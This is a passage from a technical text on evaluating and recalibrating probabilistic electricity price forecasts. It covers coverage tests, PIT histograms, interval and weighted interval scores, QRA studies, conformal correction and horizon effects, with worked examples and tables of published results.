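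Suppose a 90% interval misses 20 times in 201 days, which gives 200 pairs of consecutive days. If the misses were independent, about two of the 20 would come the day after another miss. If eight do, the counts are n00 = 168, n01 = 12, n10 = 12 and n11 = 8. The miss rate is then 6.7% after a hit and 40% after a miss, and the independence statistic is 14.9, far above the critical value of 3.84. The Kupiec statistic for the same interval is almost zero.

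Adding the two statistics gives Christoffersen's test of conditional coverage, with a critical value of 5.99 at the 5% level. The clustering statistic compares only neighbouring days, so it can fail to detect misses that tend to recur a week later.

### Overlapping forecasts

Forecasts for several days ahead can break the assumption of independence even when nothing is wrong with them. Suppose the company forecasts the price a week ahead at the end of every day, and a large power station fails without warning on the 5th of the month. Prices from the 5th to the 11th may all exceed their upper limits, because the company made all seven forecasts before the failure. These seven misses would have the same cause, so they would not be seven independent pieces of evidence against the interval.

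Correlation between overlapping forecasts can have a large effect on a coverage test. Suppose the price changes by independent, normally distributed daily steps, and each day a forecaster gives the correct 90% interval for the price a week ahead. By the formula for correlated observations, 114 of these forecasts contain about as much information on coverage as 33 independent ones. Sampling error alone would then produce measured coverage in a range of roughly 80% to 100%, compared with 84% to 96% for 114 independent forecasts. An ordinary Kupiec test would therefore reject these correct intervals several times as often as it should, and so would a test for clusters.

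One remedy is to test every seventh forecast, since these do not overlap. In 114 days, however, that leaves only about 16 forecasts.

### The probability integral transform

To check the whole distribution rather than one interval, the company can find the probability that each forecast gave to prices at or below the actual price. Statisticians call this probability the probability integral transform (PIT). For example, a price halfway between the 0.94 and 0.95 quantiles has a PIT of 0.945.

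For a calibrated forecast, the PIT is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Over 200 days, a histogram with ten bars should therefore have about 20 days in each bar, give or take eight if the days are independent. Its shape indicates the kind of fault:

- High bars at both ends mean that the distributions are too narrow. If the forecast standard deviation is 8 euros and the true one is 10, about 30 days fall in each of the outer bars.
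- A hump in the middle means that the distributions are too wide.
- A slope upwards to the right means that the forecasts are too low, and a slope downwards that they are too high.

Maciejowska and colleagues also describe a formal version, Berkowitz's test, which converts the PIT values to a normal scale and jointly tests whether the converted values are normally distributed and independent.

PIT values can form a flat histogram without being independent. Pinson and colleagues demonstrate this with almost 1,000 hours of wind speeds from Horns Rev, a Danish offshore wind farm. They use the distribution of all the speeds in the record as the forecast for every hour, which makes the forecast perfectly calibrated over the record. But windy hours tend to follow windy hours, so high PIT values come in long runs. In one-step-ahead forecasts, such runs show that the forecaster has ignored useful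 information, but in overlapping forecasts they can be unavoidable.

Runs also make the histogram's bars vary more than they would if the days were independent. Pinson and colleagues therefore simulate series with the same serial correlation to see how far the observed shares would differ from the intended ones if the forecast were perfect.

### The interval score

Calibration alone does not make an interval useful, since a forecaster can get correct coverage by stating a very wide interval on nine days out of ten and an absurd one on the tenth. The interval score, which electricity forecasters usually call the Winkler score, combines width and misses. For an interval from L to U with a nominal coverage of 1 − α, and an outcome y, it is

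U − L if y is inside the interval,

(U − L) + (2/α) × (L − y) if y is below L,

(U − L) + (2/α) × (y − U) if y is above U.

For the company's 90% interval of 35 to 65 euros, 2/α = 20. If the price is 50 euros, it falls inside the interval and the score is the interval's width, 30. If the price is 70 euros, it is 5 euros above the interval and the score is 30 + 20 × 5 = 130.

The score is 2/α times the sum of the pinball losses at the two limits, so it is also lowest on average at the true quantiles. In the example of the miss, the losses are 1.75 and 4.75, so the score is 20 × 6.5 = 130.

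### Scores for the whole distribution

The weighted interval score (WIS) extends this to several intervals and the median. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, set it out for forecasts of COVID-19, and *EpiFlow* (2026) calls it the de facto standard in epidemic forecasting. With K intervals, whose nominal coverages are 1 − α1 to 1 − αK, and a median m, it is

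WIS = [0.5 × |y − m| + the sum over k of (αk/2) × (interval score of interval k)] / (K + 0.5).

Suppose the company's median is 48 euros, its 50% interval runs from 42 to 55 and its 90% interval from 35 to 65. If the price is 70, the two interval scores are 73 and 130, and

WIS = (0.5 × 22 + 0.25 × 73 + 0.05 × 130) / 2.5 = 14.3.

Of this total, 1.9 comes from the widths of the intervals and 12.4 from forecasting too low. Bracher and colleagues recommend this split because it shows why one forecast beats another. They also point out that the 2014 energy competition used half the WIS, so readers should check the definition before comparing scores from different fields.

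The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) covers every quantile level. If F(x) is the forecast probability of an outcome at or below x, then

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{x ≥ y})² dx,

where 1{x ≥ y} is 1 if x is at least y and 0 otherwise. The score measures the distance between the forecast distribution and a distribution that puts all its probability on the actual outcome. For a bell curve with a mean of 50 euros and a standard deviation of 10, the CRPS is 2.3 if the price is 50 and 14.5 if it is 70. A point forecast of 50 would score 0 and 20, because the CRPS of a point forecast is its absolute error.

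Another common score, the logarithmic score, uses only the probability density at the outcome. QRA does not supply a density without further assumptions, and the two scores can rank forecasts differently. Bracher and colleagues compare two forecasts of a count, such as the hospital beds needed on a given day. The first has a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 31, and the second has a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of 27. If the count turns out to be 190, the first forecast gets the better logarithmic score because its tail is slightly heavier. The second gets the better WIS (87.8 against 103.9, where lower is better) because its quantiles are closer to 190. A hospital that had prepared for the 0.95 quantile would have had 128 beds under the second forecast and 118 under the first, which supports using the WIS for this purpose.

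Intervals with better coverage can still have a worse pinball loss. *Smoothing Quantile Regression Averaging* reports that symmetric intervals from conformal prediction contained 87.8% of German prices at a nominal 90%, compared with 87.0% for historical simulation. But their pinball loss over 99 percentiles was slightly higher, at 5.873 against 5.856. This is probably because symmetric limits fit lopsided errors poorly.

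### The first QRA study

The first test of QRA used most of the calibration checks but none of the scores. Nowotarski and Weron took hourly prices from the area of Jersey Central Power and Light, in the PJM market, from 22 August 2010 to 14 January 2012. Their 12 models were mostly variants of autoregression, some with special treatment of price spikes, and half of them used the temperature as well as past prices. The models began forecasting on 11 February 2011. From 23 September, after about seven months of stored forecasts, the researchers built intervals for 114 days in five ways:

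- ARX is an autoregressive model with temperature, with intervals from its own past errors.
- SNARX is the same equation fitted without assuming bell-shaped errors. An earlier study had found its intervals the best of the 12 models'.
- The simple mean of the 12 forecasts, with intervals from its past errors.
- LAD averaging of the 12 forecasts, again with intervals from past errors.
- QRA on the 12 forecasts.

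| Method | Coverage, 50% interval | Coverage, 90% interval | Mean width, 50% ($/MWh) | Mean width, 90% ($/MWh) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARX | 69.74% | 96.13% | 8.63 | 21.28 |
| SNARX | 56.51% | 94.23% | 6.09 | 20.73 |
| Simple mean | 58.63% | 94.44% | 6.32 | 25.73 |
| LAD averaging | 56.36% | 93.64% | 6.73 | 26.20 |
| QRA | 53.55% | 92.07% | 6.40 | 21.10 |

QRA came closest to nominal coverage at both the 50% and 90% levels, though every method's intervals contained the actual price too often. These averages come from 2,736 hourly prices, but the 24 prices of one day share the same weather and forecasting information. If all the hours were independent, sampling error would put the coverage of a calibrated 90% interval between 89% and 91%. If the 24 hours always hit or missed together, the range would be 84% to 96%. The true range is presumably somewhere between these, so QRA's 92.07% may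 well be consistent with calibrated intervals. ARX's 69.74% for a 50% interval is too high under either assumption.

Because the hours are related, Nowotarski and Weron ran Christoffersen's tests on each of the 24 hourly series separately. The test of unconditional coverage checks only the miss rate. At the 5% level, ARX failed it in 21 hours for the 50% interval and 17 for the 90% interval. QRA passed in most hours, but even at the 1% level it failed the conditional test in two peak hours and the unconditional test in four. About one test in 100 would fail by chance at that level, so QRA's intervals were probably miscalibrated at peak times.

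The study is less clear about whether QRA beat the best single model. SNARX's intervals were narrower on average than QRA's at both levels, yet they contained more prices. QRA's intervals had a lower median width, $19.51 against $20.64 at the 90% level, which suggests that QRA widened its intervals more on some days. Deciding which set was better requires a measure such as the interval score, and Nowotarski and Weron did not report one.

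### The Nord Pool follow-up

QRA had a clearer advantage in the second test. Nowotarski and Weron (2014), in *Merging quantile regression with forecast averaging to obtain more accurate interval forecasts*, applied it to day-ahead prices on Nord Pool, the Nordic exchange. They combined forecasts from six models: three kinds of autoregression, a jump model, a neural network and a factor model. According to Weron, they fitted the quantile regression to four weeks of forecasts and tested it on the last 26 weeks of 2013. The benchmarks were an ordinary autoregression (AR) and a semi-parametric one (SNAR).

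| Method | Coverage, 50% interval | Coverage, 90% interval | Mean width, 50% (€/MWh) | Mean width, 90% (€/MWh) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AR | 77.50% | 97.53% | 4.55 | 11.14 |
| SNAR | 61.93% | 96.41% | 2.76 | 9.33 |
| QRA | 49.77% | 89.33% | 2.23 | 6.78 |

QRA's coverage was almost exactly right, and its 90% intervals were 27% narrower than SNAR's. Part of this advantage may come from fitting QRA to much more recent data. The benchmarks were calibrated on seven months of data, so their intervals would have been too wide if the market had recently become calmer.

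Neither test lasted long enough to show how QRA behaves when a market becomes more volatile. The German and Spanish test in *Smoothing Quantile Regression Averaging* included the pandemic and the 2022 energy crisis, and QRA's 90% intervals covered only about 84% of outcomes. Chance is unlikely to explain that shortfall, because sampling error over 2,377 independent days is only about 1.2 percentage points either way. In both markets, the intervals failed the Kupiec test for more than half of the 24 hours, even at the 1% level.

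### Failures that an average can hide

Average coverage is the share of hits over all forecasts. Conditional coverage is the share of hits under conditions the forecaster could have known in advance, such as the hour, the season or the expected price. Christoffersen's test checks only one such condition, whether the previous forecast was a hit.

A prediction interval can have the right coverage on average but the wrong coverage on every type of day. Suppose four days in five are ordinary and the rest have a power-station outage, and a 90% interval contains 98% of prices on ordinary days and 58% on outage days. Its average coverage is 0.8 × 98% + 0.2 × 58% = 90%. The company would hold too much cash on ordinary days and far too little during outages, when it needs the cash.

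The simple mean in the New Jersey study had a milder form of this fault. Its 90% intervals contained 94.44% of prices overall, but they contained every price from hour 11 to hour 16. An interval with no misses in 114 days has a Kupiec statistic of 24, so the intervals for those hours were too wide. They performed somewhat better for the rest of the day.

Looking for such failures leaves little data for each test. Splitting a year into four seasons leaves about 91 days for each hour, so measured coverage has a sampling error of about six percentage points either way. Running many tests also produces false alarms. A perfectly calibrated forecast should fail about one of 24 tests at the 5% level. Failures in several neighbouring hours, or in the same hours in two successive periods, are better evidence of a fault than an isolated failure.

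### Why extreme outcomes make a misleading test

If a company that fears price spikes judges its forecasts only on the days when spikes occurred, the test is biased against good forecasts. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) shows how with 10,000 simulated outcomes. Each outcome is the sum of a predictable part with variance 1/3 and noise with variance 2/3. The perfect forecaster knows the predictable part, a second forecaster always gives the long-run average, and an "extremist" adds 2.5 to every perfect forecast.

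| Forecaster | Mean absolute error, all outcomes | Mean absolute error, highest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.64 | 1.35 |
| Long-run average | 0.80 | 2.04 |
| Extremist | 2.51 | 1.16 |

The extremist is by far the worst forecaster overall, but it scores best when only the highest outcomes are counted. An outcome usually reaches the top 5% partly because of high noise, which nobody could have predicted, so even the perfect forecaster's predictions are too low in those cases. The extremist's false alarms happen on other days, so they aren't counted.

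Coverage has the same problem. In this simulation, the perfect forecaster's 90% interval would contain only about half of the highest 5% of outcomes, even though it is calibrated. Low coverage of British prices above £200 therefore does not prove that a forecast is bad. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) warns that sorting past forecasts by outcome is enough to create the bias. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) cites two recent studies that still scored weather forecasts only when an extreme event occurred.

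Lerch and colleagues recommend grouping cases by the forecast instead of the outcome. For example, the company can check coverage on all days when its median forecast was above 100 euros, or when its models disagreed by more than 10 euros. It knows both facts before the auction, so a calibrated interval should contain about 90% of prices in each group.

The company can concentrate on the tails by scoring the extreme quantiles on every day, so that false alarms count too. *Smoothing Quantile Regression Averaging* does this by averaging the pinball loss over the five lowest and five highest percentiles. QRA scored worse than historical simulation in both markets, at 1.845 against 1.794 in Germany and 1.214 against 1.178 in Spain.

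## Correcting intervals that miss too often

When QRA intervals fail a coverage test, they are usually too narrow. Nominal 90% intervals contained about 84% of prices in the German and Spanish tests and 85% in South Australia. A shortfall like this can come from estimation error in the tails, a change in the market, or models that all miss the same events, and each cause needs a different correction.

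### Why coverage falls short

Estimation error alone can make intervals miss too often. By the formula from Bai and colleagues, a 0.95 quantile fitted to 25 forecasts and 364 days lies above only about 92% of new prices. Gibbs and colleagues mention a simple correction from the same theory, which is to adjust the quantile level before fitting. By the formula, the company would fit its upper limit at 0.983 to get a true level of 0.95, and its lower limit at 0.017 to get 0.05. This takes almost no extra work, but it relies on the theory's assumptions that days are independent and the linear equation is correct.

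It also does nothing about a change in the market, which can leave limits fitted to calmer days too narrow.

Models that miss the same events cause a different problem. If no model in the pool uses data on power-station outages, the forecasts for an outage day look like those for any other day, so no choice of weights can widen the interval on outage days alone. QRA can only widen every interval a little, which makes the intervals wider than necessary on ordinary days and still leaves the outage prices outside.

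### Conformal recalibration

Conformal prediction is a family of methods that set the width of an interval from past forecast errors, without assuming any particular distribution for them. One of these methods, conformalised quantile regression, corrects the limits of intervals from a quantile regression such as QRA. It has four steps:

1. Split the record of past forecasts and prices. Fit QRA on one part and reserve the other, which has n days.
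2. For each reserved day, calculate QRA's interval from L to U. Compare it with the price y by taking the larger of L − y and y − U. This is the day's distance.
3. Sort the n distances from smallest to largest. For a nominal coverage of 1 − α, multiply n + 1 by 1 − α, round up, and select the distance with that rank.
4. Subtract the selected distance from tomorrow's lower limit and add it to tomorrow's upper limit.

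*Enhanced Renewable Energy Forecasting using Context-Aware Conformal Prediction* (2025) gives the distance formula, and the rank rule follows Kath and Ziel's *Conformal Prediction Interval Estimations* (2019). A distance is positive if the price fell outside the interval and negative if it fell inside. For an interval of 35 to 65 euros, a price of 70 has a distance of 5, and a price of 50 has a distance of −15.

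Suppose the company reserves ten days, and the distances from its 90% intervals are −14, −12, −9, −7, −6, −4, −1, 2, 5 and 11 euros. Three of the ten prices fell outside their intervals. The rank is 11 × 0.9 = 9.9, which rounds up to 10, so the company selects the largest distance, 11 euros. If QRA's interval for tomorrow is 35 to 65, the corrected interval is 24 to 76. For 80% coverage from the same starting interval, the rank would be 11 × 0.8 = 8.8, which rounds up to 9, so the correction would be 5 euros and the interval 30 to 70. A negative correction would narrow the interval, so the method can also correct intervals that are too wide.

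### What the method guarantees

The guarantee requires the distances to be exchangeable, which means that every ordering of the ten past distances and tomorrow's is equally likely. Tomorrow's distance then has the same chance of taking any rank from 1 to 11. It is the largest of the eleven with probability 1/11, so the corrected interval contains tomorrow's price with probability 10/11, or 91%. The rule multiplies by n + 1 because multiplying by n would select the ninth of the ten distances, which gives a coverage of only 9/11, or 82%.

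This argument does not depend on the number of coefficients in QRA or the shape of the error distribution. The method therefore corrects intervals that overfitting has made too narrow, however large the effect, provided that the reserved days were not used in the fit.

Intervals with higher coverage levels need more reserved days. With ten distances, a 95% interval would require the eleventh, which doesn't exist. A 95% interval needs at least 19 reserved days, and a 98% interval needs at least 49. The guarantee holds on average over all the sets of reserved days that the company might have had. If the days are independent, the true coverage after any one correction has a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points with 10 reserved days, 4 with 60 and 1.6 with 364.

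Recalibration corrects only average coverage. It would hardly change the earlier interval that contained 98% of prices on ordinary days and 58% during outages, because its average coverage is already 90%.

Electricity prices are not exchangeable, since volatile days come in runs and markets change. If the errors grow after the reserved days end, the correction is too small. Kath and Ziel warn against using the method on series with strong structural breaks. They divided their days at random between fitting and calibration so that both contained every season, but this doesn't account for market changes in the following year. They also estimate that the method needs 25% to 50% more past data than other methods, because it can't fit the model on the reserved days.

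### Corrections that follow the market

A rolling version recalculates the correction as prices arrive, adding the newest distance and dropping the oldest. Sixty days after conditions change, a 60-day window contains only distances from the new conditions. A shorter window adapts sooner but gives a noisier correction.

*Conformal Prediction for Electricity Price Forecasting* (O'Connor, Bahloul and colleagues, 2025) includes two other methods for time series. Ensemble Batch Prediction Intervals (EnbPI) fits a model to many random resamples of the history and averages both the forecasts and the error quantiles, so it doesn't need separate days set aside for calibration. Sequential Predictive Conformal Inference (SPCI) uses a quantile regression forest to predict the quantiles of the next error from recent errors, so it can widen the very next interval after a run of large errors.

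A feedback rule drops the assumption of exchangeability. Suppose the company widens each side of a 90% interval by 90 cents after every miss and narrows it by 10 cents after every hit. Over ten days with one miss, these changes cancel. If misses are more frequent, the interval grows until they become rarer. According to Agrawal and O'Sullivan, Brusaferri and colleagues used a more elaborate feedback rule on European day-ahead prices and raised the coverage of 80% intervals from about 74% to the target.

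### Coverage and its price in width

Kath and Ziel compared QRA with a conformal method on three sets of prices. The conformal method builds a symmetric interval around a single point forecast, and a second model predicts the size of each day's error. The method divides past errors by their predicted sizes, selects one of these ratios by the rank rule, and multiplies it by tomorrow's predicted error. If the selected ratio is 2, the interval extends 12 euros on either side of the forecast when the predicted error is 6 euros, and 6 euros on either side when the predicted error is 3 euros.

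They applied this to a lasso regression, a support vector machine and a nearest-neighbour method, which forecasts from similar past days. QRA combined the forecasts of the same three models. Each cell of the table gives the coverage of the nominal 90% intervals, their mean width and their Winkler score. Widths and scores are in euros per megawatt-hour, or dollars for the competition data.

| Prices | QRA | Conformal, lasso | Conformal, nearest neighbours | Conformal, support vector |
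|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nord Pool, 182 days | 80.9%, 6.2, 10.2 | 89.5%, 7.7, 10.8 | 90.0%, 7.7, 11.2 | 90.3%, 6.7, 9.4 |
| German intraday, 831 days | 83.3%, 17.5, 31.5 | 90.0%, 17.7, 26.5 | 89.4%, 32.7, 49.6 | 90.2%, 20.2, 30.1 |
| 2014 competition, 365 days | 87.4%, 30.4, 48.6 | 87.7%, 21.4, 52.0 | 85.4%, 40.2, 142.7 | 86.2%, 24.5, 67.5 |

On Nord Pool, the three sets of conformal intervals had nearly perfect coverage but were 8% to 24% wider than QRA's, and QRA had a better Winkler score than two of them. In the German intraday market, the conformal intervals around the lasso forecast were hardly wider than QRA's and contained many more prices, so QRA's intervals were too wide in some places and too narrow in others. On the competition data, the conformal intervals also contained fewer than 90% of prices, and QRA had the best Winkler score. Prices in that test year may have differed too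 much from earlier ones for the coverage guarantee to hold.

Kath and Ziel fitted QRA's weights on only eight weeks of forecasts, while the conformal method used 330 days of data. The shortage of data may have hurt QRA, but Nowotarski and Weron's version used even less data and a different pool of models, and its intervals covered 89.33% of the Nord Pool prices from the same half-year. Kath and Ziel suggest that the mix of models may explain such differences. The 80.9% figure therefore applies to one pool of models, and QRA can do much better on the same prices.

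O'Connor and colleagues found a similar trade-off in Irish data from 2019 to 2022. They tested nominal 80% intervals from four models: LEAR, nearest neighbours, a random forest and LightGBM (boosted trees). On day-ahead prices, direct quantile regression fell short of 80% coverage with every model. QRA usually improved on it but reached 80% only with the random forest, and the conformal methods had better coverage. The average Winkler score over the four models was about 45 for QRA on point forecasts, 38.4 for EnbPI and 38.6 for SPCI.

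Most of that difference came from one model, LEAR, with which QRA scored 61.8, against 37.4 for EnbPI and 35.1 for SPCI. With the two best models, the random forest and LightGBM, QRA averaged 32.3, EnbPI 32.5 and SPCI 31.5. In the balancing market, where prices are more volatile, conformal intervals reached 80% coverage in nearly every case, but their average Winkler scores were slightly worse than QRA's because the extra width added more to the scores than the avoided misses removed.

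In the Irish results, one version of QRA used forecasts from the conformal methods as its inputs, and on day-ahead prices it too reached 80% coverage with only one of the four models. Recalibration should come after QRA, because a regression on calibrated forecasts estimates new limits, and the earlier guarantee does not apply to them.

O'Connor and colleagues got the best average day-ahead score, 38.37, by averaging the limits from quantile regression, EnbPI and SPCI. In simulated battery trading, this combination earned the highest average profit in both markets, although it beat plain quantile regression by less than 2% on day-ahead prices. The simplest conformal method earned the least in both markets despite its good coverage.

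### Combining QRA with other ways of building a distribution

Lipiecki and colleagues combined QRA and conformal prediction with a third method, isotonic distributional regression (IDR). IDR assumes only that a higher forecast never makes low prices more likely. To estimate the probability of a price at or below some value, it sorts past days by forecast and finds what share of prices fell at or below that value. Wherever the share rises with the forecast, IDR averages the neighbouring days until it no longer does. Here is the calculation for a price of 47 euros or less, using four past days:

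| Forecast | Price | 47 or less? | Estimated probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 38 | Yes | 100% |
| 45 | 52 | No | 50% |
| 50 | 47 | Yes | 50% |
| 60 | 63 | No | 0% |

The second and third days are in the wrong order, so IDR gives both a probability of 50%. A new forecast of 55 is halfway between 50 and 60, so its probability is halfway between 50% and 0%, or 25%. Repeating the calculation for each past price gives a whole distribution.

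IDR has no settings to tune, and its distributions can change shape as the forecast rises. But they contain only prices from the calibration window, so they assign zero probability to a record price.

The test covered German and Spanish day-ahead prices from 27 June 2019 to 31 December 2023. The point forecasts came from LEAR, fitted to four lengths of history. Lipiecki and colleagues chose QRM, the version of QRA that averages the forecasts before the regression, because it was the most accurate. Their combination averages the probabilities from the three methods. The table shows the average pinball loss over 99 percentiles, with Germany first in each pair.

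| Test period | QRM | Conformal | IDR | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2019 to 2020 | 1.350, 0.976 | 1.369, 1.014 | 1.422, 0.986 | 1.310, 0.938 |
| 2021 | 4.189, 4.034 | 4.399, 4.208 | 4.389, 4.179 | 3.970, 3.832 |
| 2022 | 10.651, 7.136 | 10.864, 7.371 | 10.926, 7.268 | 10.199, 6.983 |
| 2023 | 4.422, 4.723 | 4.582, 4.699 | 4.336, 4.361 | 4.215, 4.369 |

The combination had a lower loss than QRM in all eight cases, by 2% to 7.5%. IDR alone did slightly better in Spain in 2023. Over the whole test, the combination was significantly more accurate than every other method.

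In both markets, IDR contributed most to the combination and conformal prediction contributed least, even though QRM alone had a lower loss than IDR in six of the eight cases. Lipiecki and colleagues measured these contributions with Shapley values, which average the gain from adding a method to each possible group of the others. IDR was weak in the tails. Over the 20 outermost percentiles in Germany in 2021, its loss was 2.176, compared with 1.819 for QRM and 1.654 for the combination.

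The combination's 90% intervals may not have contained 90% of prices, even though its losses were lower. But averaging probabilities widens a distribution when the methods disagree, which would help with intervals that are too narrow.

### When average coverage hides the spikes

Agrawal and O'Sullivan tested recalibration and QRA on the same British forecasts for 2025. Price spikes were a growing problem in this market. Between 2023 and 2025, the highest price of the year rose from £260 to £620 per megawatt-hour, while the median price varied by no more than about £18.

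The LEAR benchmark's 90% intervals contained 89.3% of the 8,759 hourly prices, but only 3 of the 52 prices above £200 (6%). Reliability is usually judged by overall coverage, which these 52 hours were too few to affect much. The neural network's intervals had the same fault.

Agrawal and O'Sullivan recalibrated the network's intervals in two ways, with separate corrections for the lower and upper limits. A static version used errors from July to December 2024 and kept the same corrections all year. A rolling version recalculated them daily from the latest 60 days of available errors. The table compares the results with those of the quantile regression forest and of QRA combining the network, the forest and LEAR.

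| Intervals | 80% interval: coverage, Winkler score | 90% interval: coverage, Winkler score | 90% interval: coverage above £150 | 90% interval: coverage above £200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 77.8%, 39.5 | 89.5%, 51.2 | 51% | 12% |
| Network, static correction | 84.8%, 39.9 | 91.2%, 51.3 | 51% | 12% |
| Network, rolling correction | 80.1%, 39.8 | 90.0%, 51.7 | 55% | 19% |
| Forest | 83.1%, 38.9 | 91.7%, 47.8 | 76% | 71% |
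| QRA on all three models | 80.4%, 35.4 | 90.0%, 44.1 | 79% | 65% |

The rolling correction brought both intervals almost exactly to their target coverage, while the static one made the 80% interval too wide. The rolling correction also made the misses of the 90% interval more even, changing them from 5.8% below and 4.7% above to 4.8% below and 5.2% above. But neither correction improved the Winkler score, and the rolling one only increased the number of the 52 highest prices inside the interval from six to ten.

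Recalibration did little to help the intervals cover price spikes, because each update applied one correction to every hour's lower limit and another to every hour's upper limit. The 90% intervals became about £1.60 wider on average, which makes little difference when a price is £100 above the upper limit. Recalibration moves the limits without adding information about which hours are likely to have a spike.

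QRA could use the forest's information about spikes. Its intervals contained 34 of the 52 prices and were on average only £0.30 wider than the network's. In the week of 2 to 8 January, prices were above £150 in 13 hours. QRA and the forest each covered 11 of them, and the network covered four. QRA's intervals that week were £51 wide on average, compared with £55 for the forest and £46 for the network.

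The forest and the network differed in how much they relied on each input, as well as in their design. When Agrawal and O'Sullivan removed the wind forecasts and refitted the models, the forest's pinball loss rose by 38% and the network's by 19%. Removing gas prices raised the forest's loss by only 2% but the network's by 20%. A combination of the two could therefore respond to both tight supply and fuel costs.

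On its own, the forest covered 37 of the 52 spikes, more than QRA did, so a buyer who cared only about those hours might prefer it. Over the whole year, however, the forest's intervals were wider than QRA's and its Winkler score was worse. Its intervals also contained only 70% of negative prices, compared with 87% for the network and 81% for QRA. At each end of the distribution, QRA's coverage was slightly below that of the stronger model but above that of the weaker one.

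Agrawal and O'Sullivan chose the £150 and £200 thresholds before looking at the test year, but the spike figures are still based on hours selected by their outcome. The Winkler scores are therefore better evidence that QRA improved the intervals and that recalibration did not. Both findings come from one market and one year. The study did not recalibrate QRA's own intervals, which already had 90.0% coverage.

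### Training for calibration directly

Another possible correction is to replace the pinball loss with one that also penalises incorrect coverage during training. *Investigating Calibration Challenges in Probabilistic Electricity Price Forecasting* (Lettner, El Ashhab and Schäfer, 2026) tested this on European day-ahead prices. Randomly switching off parts of a neural network produced a set of point forecasts, which QRA turned into quantiles. The alternative loss gave equal weight to the gap between nominal and actual coverage and to interval width.

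The results were much worse. The CRPS rose from 16.87 to 21.74, and the calibration error, an average gap between stated and observed frequencies, rose from 0.107 to 0.273. Training on batches grouped by weekday and hour didn't help. Lettner and colleagues also replaced QRA's separate linear equations with a neural network, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the loss. They suggest that dependence between successive prices may have undermined the new loss, or that the separate equations were more flexible. The evidence so far supports correcting the intervals after the fit more than changing the loss.

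### Choosing a correction

Grouping past forecasts by expected price or by disagreement between models, as in the coverage checks, also helps the company identify the fault. If coverage has been low by a similar amount in every group since the first new days, overfitting is the likely cause. Restraining the weights reduces the overfitting, and conformal recalibration corrects what remains. If coverage was right at first and then fell in every group, the market has probably changed, and a rolling correction is the better choice.

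If the misses are concentrated in one group, such as days with little spare generating capacity, a single correction will widen intervals that were already wide enough. The company then needs a model that responds to those conditions, and QRA can learn when to rely on it. Without such a model, the company can recalibrate each group separately. Exchangeability then has to hold only within each group, but every group needs its own reserved days, at least nine for a 90% interval and many more for a stable correction.

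## Why fitted weights can lose accuracy as the horizon lengthens

Some loss of accuracy at longer horizons is unavoidable, so only the rest can count against the fitted weights.

### The uncertainty that no combination can remove

A first-order autoregression is a simple model of a price that drifts back towards its long-run mean. Each day's deviation from the mean is a fixed fraction of the previous day's deviation plus a new random shock. Suppose the fraction is 0.9, the shocks are independent and normally distributed, and the deviations have a variance of 1.

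A forecaster who knows this and sees today's deviation, y, forecasts a deviation of 0.9^h × y in h days' time. The forecast accounts for 0.9^(2h) of the variance, leaving an error variance of 1 − 0.9^(2h). The correct 90% interval extends 1.645 standard deviations of the error on either side of the forecast.

| Horizon | Predictable share of variance | Standard deviation of error | Half-width of 90% interval | Expected pinball loss at τ = 0.95 |
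|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.81 | 0.44 | 0.72 | 0.045 |
| 7 days | 0.23 | 0.88 | 1.44 | 0.091 |
| 14 days | 0.05 | 0.97 | 1.60 | 0.100 |

If the price has a standard deviation of 20 euros, the half-widths of the intervals are about 14, 29 and 32 euros. The pinball loss doubles from the one-day horizon to the seven-day horizon, although the intervals are calibrated at every horizon.

In this model, the half-width cannot exceed 1.645, the half-width for a forecaster who knows only the long-run distribution. For real prices, there may be no such limit. Ghelasi and Ziel (2024) report in *From day-ahead to mid and long-term horizons* that German day-ahead prices stayed around a mean of 40 euros until late 2021, rose above 800 in 2022 and have averaged slightly under 100 since 2023. They attribute these changes to fuel prices. If the fraction in the autoregression were 1 instead of 0.9, the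 price would be a random walk with no mean to return to. The correct seven-day interval would then be √7, or about 2.6, times as wide as the one-day interval, and the interval would keep widening at longer horizons.

### Why ideal weights cannot lose to equal ones

The simplest equal-weight forecast of a quantile is the plain mean of the pool plus a constant. With the company's five forecasts, this is the QRA equation with every weight set to 0.2, so it is one of the regression's possible fits.

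The ideal coefficients for a given horizon are those with the lowest expected pinball loss over all possible outcomes, including outcomes absent from the training window. By definition, no other candidate, including equal weights, can have a lower expected loss at that horizon, whether it is one day or 30 days. This holds even if the forecasts are poor, the errors are not normal or the true relationship is not linear.

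Ideal coefficients are guaranteed to do at least as well as equal weights only if the regression contains the equal-weight combination. Plain QRA and isotonic QRA both contain it, and so does QRM if it uses the plain mean. Constrained QRA on point forecasts does not, because it has no intercept. A lasso penalty changes what the regression minimises, so the resulting coefficients can have a higher expected pinball loss than equal weights. The median of the pool is not a weighted sum with fixed weights, so even ideal QRA could have a higher expected loss than the median plus a constant.

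Suppose QRA does worse than the mean plus a constant at a long horizon, in a test long enough to rule out bad luck. Then either the coefficients contain estimation error, the relationship between forecasts and prices has changed since the training window, or the company fitted the coefficients to the wrong target.

### How the possible gain shrinks

Ideal weights cannot be less accurate than equal weights, but they may be only slightly more accurate. Elliott (2011), in *Forecast Combination when Outcomes are Difficult to Predict*, showed that the improvement is small when the forecasts' errors have a large part in common. Weights that sum to one leave the common part unchanged, so it has no effect on which weights are ideal. Even ideal weights that are far from equal may therefore reduce the total error only slightly.

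The error that the forecasts share usually grows with the horizon, because more can happen before the outcome that no model could have foreseen. Suppose two forecasts have individual errors with standard deviations of 5 and 10 euros, plus a shared error, and all three errors are normal and independent. The best weights that sum to one are 0.8 and 0.2, whatever the size of the shared error.

| Standard deviation of shared error | Combined error, best weights | Combined error, equal weights | Reduction in pinball loss from best weights |
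|---|---|---|---|
| 5 euros | 6.7 euros | 7.5 euros | 11% |
| 20 euros | 20.5 euros | 20.8 euros | 1.3% |

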